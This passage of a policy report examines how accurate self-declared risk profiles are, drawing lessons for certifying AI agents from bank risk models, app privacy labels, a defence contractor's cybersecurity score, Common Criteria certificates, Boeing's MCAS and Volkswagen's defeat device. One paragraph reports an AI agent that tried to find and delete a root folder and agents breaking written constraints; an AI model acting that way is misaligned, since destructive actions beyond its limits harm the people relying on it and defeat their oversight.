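The threat of rescission gives a company a strong reason to answer carefully if it expects to need its insurance. The threat is weaker if the company thinks an attack is unlikely, because Travelers checked the answer against ICS's systems only after the attack. If a company has a 5% chance each year of a $1 million claim, and its insurer would always discover the false answer and rescind, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. That is slightly less than the refund vendor saved by its omission, although the risk recurs every year.

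Rescission can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the form. Travelers and ICS agreed that the policy would cover no "person or entity", so anyone with a claim against ICS over the attack could no longer collect from the policy. If an insurer rescinded an AI vendor's policy, people harmed by the vendor's agent might be left with a claim against a company that couldn't pay. An insurer that can rescind a policy after a loss also has less reason to check the answers before selling it.

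### Banks that estimated their own risk

The best measurements of under-declaration come from banking. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with *capital*, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses don't immediately make the bank insolvent. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan.

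*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 45 German banks that chose this approach. Supervisors had to approve the models for one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank reported some estimates that determined its required capital and others that did not yet count. Many firms had loans of both kinds from different banks, so the study could compare estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they counted, which reduced the capital required by 12.5 to 17.5%.

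The estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. Banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06% for the loans they rated safest, but 0.53% of those loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because on average they charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates were used to set capital requirements. Estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain from low estimates.

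The banks do not appear to have simply rewritten their figures, since estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors might well have noticed a larger change. The understatement was worse in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues, who do not accuse the banks of fraud, suggest that banks could lower an estimate by ignoring unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers. That would be close to choosing not to look, though the data can't show what individual bankers knew. Some of the bias may also have been unconscious, because the bank whose model is most optimistic about a firm tends to offer it the best terms and win its business.

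Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied large loans made jointly by several banks, each of which had to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk, especially for private firms, about which outsiders know less. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the estimates left out relevant information.

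Banks can disagree honestly about a borrower, as a Federal Reserve Board study points out. This objection applies more to Plosser and Santos's comparison between banks than to the German study by Behn and colleagues, which could also compare loans under the two sets of rules within the same bank. Behn and colleagues found the worst understatement among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital mattered more for risky ones. Both results fit the incentive to save capital, the first because a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital, and the second because a high estimate needs a larger cut to save the same amount. The findings may not conflict, since the studies measured bias in different ways, but each gives less support to the incentive explanation because it could account for either pattern.

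These studies are good evidence that self-reported risk tends to fall when a low figure saves money, even in a closely supervised industry, but they are a poor guide to how far it would fall for AI agents. A bank's default estimate is a judgement, so the bank can lower it a little without lying outright. The nearest equivalents for AI are the likelihood scores in Singapore's ARC framework and a developer's opinion of its model's skill. Omitting a payment tool from a profile is more like a bank leaving a loan out of its accounts, which neither study covered.

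Bank regulators can also compare the estimates with years of recorded defaults, a kind of record that AI certifiers mostly lack. Even so, German supervisors missed the pattern or failed to act on it. Behn and colleagues note that supervisors assessed models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. Certifiers who review one vendor's form at a time could easily miss a similar pattern.

### What developers may not know

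The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had much less support for measuring risk than banks, which have whole departments for it. They came from different product teams, and in sessions of about an hour they ranked risks in their own products and explained how they had tried to control one. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, and one of these nine spoke of having "zero resources available". Ten had difficulty assessing the risks at all, for example because no public benchmark resembled their product.

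Fifteen of the 35 also described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their job. One worked on a system that combined agents from several teams. Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that the tool's team did not consider a priority. Either of them could describe their own part accurately on a certifier's form and still leave out something important in another part.

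Some developers may also declare limits that the agent doesn't have. IBM's teams often set rules for their agents through written instructions, and eight participants worried that agents would break them. One said that "the constraints are not really constraints". A developer who has told an agent not to share customers' data might honestly declare that it can't, even though nothing in the software prevents it. One team learned from the company's cybersecurity staff that its agent had tried to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains everything else.

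The interviews also provide plenty of evidence for the incentives in the model. Twenty-two participants said that reducing risks added engineering costs, ten said that it competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. A developer under these pressures might be slow to investigate a tool that could add another month of work, without ever deciding to hide it. A certifier who sees only the finished form would struggle to tell this delay from ordinary ignorance.

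Lee and colleagues did not ask about capability declarations, so their figures can't show how common under-declaration is or how much of it is deliberate. The participants all worked for one company and had experience dealing with agents' risks, so they probably knew more than most developers. The counts include only people who raised a subject in conversation, and others may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

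If ignorance is a common cause, heavier penalties for lying will achieve less than they do in the model, because a developer can't report what nobody on the team knows. Penalties for careless omissions could still help by giving managers a reason to fund a proper search. Better questions on the form would also help. For example, "Which accounts does each tool log in with, and what can those accounts do?" shows an honest developer where to look and which answers have to come from another team.

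## How accurate have self-declarations been in software security and privacy?

Interviews can suggest why a declaration might be wrong, but measuring how often declarations are wrong requires comparing them with the products. Researchers have done this for thousands of apps, whose developers must describe the data they collect. There is less evidence on software security. It includes a defence contractor's very inaccurate score, an attestation form that the US government no longer requires, and a certification scheme in which vendors write the document that determines what a laboratory tests.

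### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app in its store. Developers choose from a list of 32 kinds of data, such as email address or precise location, and state why they collect each one. Google introduced a similar label, the Data Safety section, in 2022. On both stores, developers must also declare what an app's *software development kits* (SDKs) collect. SDKs are ready-made components from other companies that show adverts, count users or report crashes.

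A privacy label is much like a capability profile, since the developer reports what data the software collects by choosing from a fixed list, and the store accepts many of the answers without checking them. The main difference is that privacy labels are used to inform users rather than to select tests.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran iPhone apps for three minutes each, recorded the data they sent over the internet, and compared this with the privacy labels their developers had written. Of the 5,102 apps tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had at least one error in their labels. The labels of 3,281 apps omitted some data, those of 1,628 gave the wrong purpose for some data, and those of 677 gave only some of the purposes.

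The 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and sampled only from those that used functions returning sensitive data or had a label that disagreed with the app's privacy policy. But their system missed many errors in the apps it tested. Four students found 122 errors by exploring 81 apps by hand, and the system found only about 60% of them, partly because it couldn't log in to many of the apps.

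For *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues compared the behavior of popular free apps with their Google labels several times over a year. In September 2023, 81% of nearly 4,000 apps collected or shared data that their developers hadn't declared. This figure probably overstates rule-breaking, because the researchers counted data as collected when an app called a function that returned it, whereas Google exempts data that never leaves the phone. Their figure for undeclared sharing, based on network traffic, was 44%, but this may also include some transfers that Google exempts, such as those to companies that process data for the developer.

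Developers rarely corrected their labels. Of the 3,363 apps with discrepancies in March 2023, only 81 had no discrepancies by June, while 72 other apps whose labels had been accurate in March had become inaccurate.

The newest measurement, published in September 2026, covers Apple's Vision Pro headset. For *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a device that operated 324 apps for 20 minutes each. They found violations in 188 apps, which is 58% of all those tested and 76% of the 247 that sent data. The violations include errors in privacy policies as well as in labels.

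Xiong and colleagues also examined *privacy manifests*, machine-readable declarations that Apple uses for automated checks when it reviews an app. A false manifest can mislead that review. Only 84 of the apps had a manifest, and 41 of those were wrong. In 23 cases, the developer declared that the app did no tracking, but the app sent data to known tracking companies.

Other researchers have compared Google's labels with the same apps' privacy policies. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage et al., 2026) found discrepancies for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) found at least one discrepancy for over 90% of 6,051 apps. A discrepancy doesn't show which declaration is wrong, and lawyers often write policies broadly to cover data that an app might collect later. But Silva and colleagues also analysed the games' code and found that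 the labels covered only 36% of potential requests for sensitive data, compared with 67% for the policies.

| Study | Apps | What researchers compared with the declaration | Apps with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Data sent | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 4,000 free Android apps | Data accessed or sent | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | Data sent | 58% |
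| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policy | 53% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policy | Over 90% |

The share of apps with at least one error also depends on the number of answers each app gives. Khatun and Bello compared 14 categories of data, once for collection and once for sharing, which makes 28 possible disagreements per app. If errors were independent, an error rate of only 8% per answer would leave 90% of apps with at least one. The actual rate of disagreement was much higher, at about a third of disclosures. By the same arithmetic, if capability profiles had 13 items, as ARC's list of capabilities does, a 5% error rate per item would leave about half of them with at least one error.

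### Mistakes and concealment

Many errors in labels look like honest mistakes about other companies' code. Xiao and colleagues found 18 popular SDKs whose makers had published guides to filling in Apple's label, and 14 of the guides were incorrect, incomplete or vague. For example, the analytics company Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed it would have submitted a false label.

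Xiong and colleagues found that only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer collected directly. Arkalakis and colleagues attribute more of the problem to developers, tracing discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases. They define collection more broadly, which may explain part of the difference.

*Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) reports that 15 of 41 Android developers surveyed said they did not sort their data into Google's categories at all. Several of them believed that their apps collected no data, which may have been true. The surveyed developers were generally more confident about knowing what their apps collected than about translating it into Google's terms.

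Other developers declare too much. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, emailed thousands of Android developers about oddities in their labels. Some replied that Google looked only for undeclared data, so they ticked every box. One called it "safe to declare all possible data collected". A certifier that punished only omissions could get the same result. If every vendor declared every capability, the scoping rule would select every test and the profile would save no work.

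Some developers also appear to have concealed their data practices. Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who declared that they collected data to make the app work but used it for advertising, and suggest that some may have meant to deceive users. In addition, 169 apps sent private data through the phone's web browser, which Apple's rules arguably exempt from the label. The app-building company Appy Pie made 15 of the apps with false labels. All 15 were labeled as collecting no data, but at least one sent users' locations to Appy Pie's own servers.

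Network traffic can't prove what a developer intended. One trade union's app sent members' social security numbers to a messaging company, OneSignal, without declaring it. OneSignal receives such data only if the developer writes code to send it, so somebody on the team must have known. But that person may not have been the one who filled in the label, or may have thought that data sent to a supplier didn't need to be declared.

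Asking developers doesn't settle it either. Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Two agreed to improve their declarations. Others cited SDK documentation, argued that their labels already covered the data, or disputed the researchers' classification of it. Developers who knowingly submitted false labels were probably among the least likely to reply.

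One encouraging result of the Vision Pro study is that none of the apps sent raw sensor readings over the internet. The headset tracks its wearer's eyes and hands, but Apple's operating system processes these readings itself and mostly keeps them from apps, so the protection doesn't depend on what a developer declares.

### A contractor's score

US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must protect it with the 110 security controls in SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each missing control, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A contractor with none of the controls scores −203. Since late 2020, contractors have needed a recent score on file to compete for many contracts, and most have calculated it themselves.

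In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant had found 22% of the controls in place, or about 24 of the 110, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

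The two scores are 18 months apart, so the lower one doesn't prove the higher one was false when MORSECORP submitted it. However, it is hard to see how a company could lose 246 points in that time without noticing. The company may have misunderstood the controls at first, but from July 2022 it knew the government had a false score on file. It admitted these facts in its March 2025 settlement.

Arnold & Porter's *Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) notes that even the corrected score was higher than the consultant's. The corrected score may still have been accurate, because the Justice Department describes the controls as missing only up to February 2023, and the company may have raised its score by fixing them.

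Two of MORSECORP's other failures show why a score is hard to check from outside. Until January 2021, the company had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems describing the system's boundaries, how it met the security requirements, and what it connected to. Without such a plan, neither the company nor an assessor could be sure which computers the score was supposed to cover. MORSECORP also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the government's requirements, so part of the problem, as with the apps, lay in a service that somebody else ran.

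The false score came to light through a whistleblower, who sued under a law that lets private citizens claim a share of what the government recovers. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. Foley (2025) notes that the settlement does not mention any theft of government data, so a breach did not expose the score. Rewards like this raise the chance of discovery, but mainly when somebody inside the company knows the truth.

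The Defense Department has been trying to rely less on self-scoring through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Level 1 covers basic protections, which contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 controls, which either the contractor or an accredited outside firm assesses, depending on the contract. At Level 3, according to SecurityWeek, a government team assesses the contractor every three years against a further 24 requirements.

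The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessments. The second phase was due to greatly expand the use of outside assessments a year later. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended it and began a 60-day review, as part of an effort to reduce the burden on contractors and make it easier for companies to take part, according to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026). The first phase and the underlying security duties stayed in force, and BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary.

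Outside assessments are a burden, especially for small firms, but MORSECORP's case suggests that they can be worth it. In a single review, a consultant found a gap that the government had missed for a year and a half.

### Signing for secure development

For ordinary commercial software, the US government relied on signed statements from producers. In May 2021, after attackers had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity. It led to a rule in September 2022 that federal agencies could use certain software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices. The government approved a standard form for these attestations in March 2024.

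On the form, the producer's chief executive or a delegate confirmed that the company

- built the software in secure environments;
- made a good-faith effort to secure its sources of code;
- kept records of where the code and its components came from;
- checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a similar process.

These items came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a longer list of good practices. The signature helped determine whether an agency could use the product, but it did not trigger any tests. Agencies could ask for evidence, and a producer could submit an outside assessment instead of its own attestation. A producer could sign truthfully and still sell software with serious flaws, because the form covered its development practices rather than the product.

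The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew its rule on 23 January 2026. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes OMB's director, Russell Vought, who called the rule's processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies can still choose to use the form.

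Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that almost any company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements, and that his group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster expect more uncertainty for suppliers now that each agency can set its own rules (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

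Lipner's argument is strongest for large companies that already followed the practices. A small supplier that didn't would have had to spend money on improvements, lose federal customers or sign falsely. The rule was meant to bring about improvements, so some burden was a sign that it was working. But Vought reasonably called the process unproven. There seems to be no published comparison of the signed forms with what suppliers actually did, so nobody can say how many were accurate. The government could have estimated this by checking a random sample of suppliers.

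### Certificates for a target the vendor wrote

The closest precedent for choosing AI safety tests from a self-declared profile is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and firewalls. The United States, Canada and several European countries developed it in the 1990s so that vendors wouldn't need a separate evaluation in each country.

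The vendor writes a document called a *Security Target*. It identifies the product and version, states which parts the evaluation covers, describes the threats and the expected environment, and lists the security functions the vendor claims. An accredited laboratory checks that the document is complete and consistent, and then evaluates the product against it. In the notation used earlier, the Security Target is the declared profile *d*, and the laboratory carries out *T(d)*.

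The laboratory may do this work well and still miss what matters to a buyer. As GCN (2007) explained, the Common Criteria do not dictate a product's features or even require it to be secure. Suppose a firewall has a web page where administrators change its settings, and the vendor leaves it outside the Security Target. The laboratory would test how the firewall filters traffic, and the certificate would be accurate, but an attacker could still break in through the page.

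Many buyers looked mainly at the *evaluation assurance level*, a number from 1 to 7. A higher level requires more evidence that the product does what its Security Target claims, but it doesn't require the product to claim more. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be running ten times as many prompts for the risks already on the list. This would make the results for those risks more reliable but wouldn't add any of the missed tests.

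Assumptions about a product's surroundings can weaken a certificate too. In 2005 Microsoft's Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 received certificates at level 4, which sounded impressive, although attackers regularly broke into both products. *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), a post on the blog TaoSecurity, explained that the requirements behind the certificate mattered more than the level. Those requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile and made only casual attempts to get around security. It also assumed that any other systems on the network were under the same management, but neither assumption held for a Windows computer connected to the internet.

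A *protection profile* is a set of security requirements for a class of products. Anyone, including a vendor, can write one, but government bodies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote many of the standard ones. The NSA wrote the profile used for Windows, so having someone other than the vendor write a profile did not guarantee realistic assumptions.

Around 2010, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees these evaluations in the United States, began to move away from general assurance levels. It now relies on protection profiles, which specify requirements and tests for particular types of product. The vendor still writes a Security Target but has to include the profile's requirements, so a firewall vendor can't drop an inconvenient one. Some buyers worried that evaluations without a high assurance level were less thorough. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted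 Assurance Protection Profiles* describes the profiles in its subtitle as "Different, Not Less Secure", though Corsec is a consultancy that helps vendors obtain certificates.

This approach would have helped with the electricity supplier's agent. A profile for customer-service agents could require a test for unauthorised refunds whenever an agent connects to a billing system, whatever permissions the vendor believes the agent has. The vendor would then only have to declare the connection, which is much harder to overlook than a setting in the billing account.

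Product-wide profiles work less well for new kinds of product. According to GovLoop's *Common Criteria What Some Vendors Don’t Tell You*, when virtualisation (software that runs several virtual computers on one machine) was new, the standard profiles didn't suit it, and vendors wrote their own. Corsec notes that a product without a suitable profile can still be evaluated against a custom Security Target, which brings back the original problem. AI agents gain new abilities so quickly that any profile for them would need frequent updates. Unusual features would also go untested if the profile didn't cover them.

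The Common Criteria have one clear advantage over most certification of AI agents, because Security Targets are usually public. Microsoft (2025) names the exact versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server that its latest Security Target covers. A careful buyer can therefore find out what a laboratory examined and what it was told to assume, but Microsoft's document is 251 pages long and few buyers will read it.

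### Which errors come to light

The four cases differ in what depended on the declaration and in who checked it:

| Case | What the declaration decided | Who checked it | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy labels | What users learned about an app | Mostly academic researchers | Undeclared data in a large share of apps |
| Defence scores | Whether a contractor could compete for many contracts | In MORSECORP's case, a consultant | 104 reported, −142 on assessment |
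| Secure-software form | Whether agencies could use a product | Usually nobody outside the company | Unknown |
| Common Criteria | What a laboratory evaluated | The laboratory | Accurate certificates that left out realistic attacks |

The errors in the last column can't be compared as rates because they were discovered in such different ways. MORSECORP's score is public because the gap was enormous, somebody sued, and the government took up the case. A contractor that reported 104 when it should have reported 95 would probably never attract a lawsuit. Because every settlement of this kind involves a disputed declaration, settlements can't show whether 1% of contractors misreport their scores or 90% do.

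Suppose that out of 1,000 contractors, 300 overstate their scores by a few points and ten by more than 100, and that investigators catch only two of the ten. Nearly a third of the contractors would have submitted false scores, most of them only slightly wrong, but someone who judged by the published cases would think that false scores were very rare and always extreme.

The label studies are better evidence because researchers mostly chose the apps without knowing which labels were wrong, but these studies are also biased. Xiao and colleagues partly selected apps whose labels and policies disagreed, and Arkalakis and colleagues tested only free apps, which often depend on advertising SDKs. Both choices probably raised the measured error rate. Short automated tests lowered it because they may miss data that an app sends only after the user logs in or makes a purchase.

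Error rates from app stores may also overstate the error rate in AI certification. App developers pay nothing to fill in a form that few people check closely, whereas applicants for a certificate such as AIUC-1 pay for an audit and expect questions. But agents, like apps, contain a lot of code and services from other companies, and their permissions are harder to observe than an app's network traffic. A certifier could measure its own error rate by fully inspecting a random sample of all the systems it certifies.

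## What happened when aircraft and car makers described their own software to regulators?

Regulators of aircraft and cars have far more power than an app store. They employ engineers, run their own tests and can keep a product off the market. But they can't examine everything, so they too rely partly on what manufacturers tell them when deciding where to look. Boeing's description of one flight-control system no longer matched the system by the time regulators approved the aircraft. Volkswagen left illegal software off a list it had to submit. Tesla classified a driving feature by what it intended the feature to do, which kept the feature outside California's reporting rules for self-driving tests.

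### A flight-control system that outgrew its description

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

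MCAS had become much more powerful during development. At first it worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing let MCAS activate at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. On a US Air Force tanker, Boeing had used a gentler version that took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

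The higher limit made the pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In that time the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing, while the new limit allowed it to continue for more than nine seconds.

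Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly cited this finding in internal documents but never reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA relies on manufacturers to identify which changes from earlier models are significant, according to an inspector general's report described in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The scoping rule therefore depended partly on the manufacturer's own opinion of what mattered.

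In 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. They worried that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The staff decided to use the name MCAS internally but to present the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan.

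This description was technically accurate, as the House committee concedes, and it was less misleading when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing also indicated early on that MCAS would not activate often, which is why it didn't get a detailed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). After the redesign, that reassurance needed another look. But news of the change reached only some of the people and documents that mattered:

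| Document or FAA staff | What happened after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed function |
| Revised hazard assessment | Boeing wrote it but did not submit it to the FAA |
| FAA test pilots | They knew, and flew the aircraft with the change |
| FAA engineer reviewing the system safety assessment | He did not know when he recommended letting Boeing approve it |
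| FAA official responsible for pilot training requirements | The official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing |

The first row comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The other rows come mainly from the inspector general's 2020 timeline, as reported in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Courthouse News likewise reports that staff involved in flight tests knew about the revision but certification engineers did not.

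A Boeing pilot requested the change to the pilots' manual about three hours after senior Boeing managers approved the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of their decision.

Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the certification work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company in late 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, and it eventually delegated them all. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that the FAA had enough experienced people to oversee this work, though it did not object to delegation itself, which aviation authorities around the world use. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people.

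### How a hazard rating limited the analysis

Aviation engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it, so it works as a second scoping rule. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor", so it didn't have to calculate how likely that failure was.

The rating for a more serious MCAS failure was "hazardous", which normally means it may happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing's calculation included a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions at all:

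*10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷*

The system itself then had to achieve only 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard approach and thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. An assumption about when the software would matter had made the requirement a thousand times less strict. Singapore's ARC framework allows a similar relaxation when a developer gives a risk a low likelihood score because of the setting.

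A "catastrophic" rating would have brought in a stricter principle, that no single failure should be able to cause the catastrophe, and a design that relied on one sensor would have been hard to defend. One internal Boeing analysis identified a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but accepted it as extremely unlikely. The revised hazard assessment stated that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing treated the analysis as internal and did not submit the revised assessment for review, so the FAA engineers who might have challenged the ratings did not see the strongest evidence against them.

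According to the joint review, if a fuller description had helped FAA technical staff understand MCAS, they would probably have required an *issue paper*, a formal document for settling how a manufacturer will meet the rules. The review team thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. None of the 88 issue papers produced during the 737 MAX's certification was specifically about MCAS. Official investigations rarely come closer than this to identifying a missed test, though nobody can be sure what the FAA would have done with the finding.

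### Boeing's account and the reforms

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new. It also said that it had told the FAA about the low-speed function many times and that FAA staff had seen the function working in flight tests. The committee agrees that Boeing did not conceal the system's existence but objects to how Boeing presented it. The joint review found that information about MCAS was scattered across several documents and reached disconnected groups within the FAA.

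These accounts are mostly compatible. A regulator can receive every fact about a system and still test the wrong things if those facts don't reach the people who choose the tests. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules, which counts against the rules as much as it counts in Boeing's favour.

Some of the evidence points to deception as well as poor communication. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022, and the other was never charged. The 2013 plan to play MCAS down also came before the redesign that made Boeing's description of it out of date.

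Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information on systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they disclosed. Before the FAA delegates decisions on critical design features to a manufacturer, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Each of these provisions addresses something that went wrong with MCAS.

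Boeing (2021) said it had made significant changes to its safety practices, including a company-wide system for managing safety. *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, recommended revising the rule that governs updated versions of old aircraft so that it deals with new technology. The audit's web page still lists that recommendation as open.

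### The device Volkswagen did not list

Carmakers need a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. In their applications they must list every *auxiliary emission control device*, meaning any part or software that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls accordingly. Some are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is an illegal *defeat device*.

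Volkswagen's four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that recognised official emissions tests, which Volkswagen did not list for regulators. The software detected a test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

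Volkswagen's software worked because the test was predictable. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while its steering wheel barely moves, which rarely happens on a road. Repeating the test would have given the same clean result each time. An honest list from Volkswagen would have given the EPA grounds to refuse the certificate, not just a reason to add a test. Volkswagen's omission therefore differs from the electricity supplier's case, where the tester missed some tests but got accurate results from those it ran.

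Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta averaged 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. A BMW X5 was generally at or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the road conditions. The two Volkswagens used different technologies to clean their exhaust, and DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that emissions were too high with both, so a fault in one component couldn't explain the results.

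The researchers did not need to know what was in Volkswagen's application, or even to suspect fraud, to detect the high emissions, but their measurements could not show the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

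The EPA then told all carmakers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. Within weeks, in November 2015, the extra testing led the EPA to accuse Volkswagen of using a defeat device in larger diesel engines too. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists several Audis with such engines among the affected models. Since 2017 the European Union has also required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads.

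### Tesla's Level 2 classification

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, divides driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when asked.

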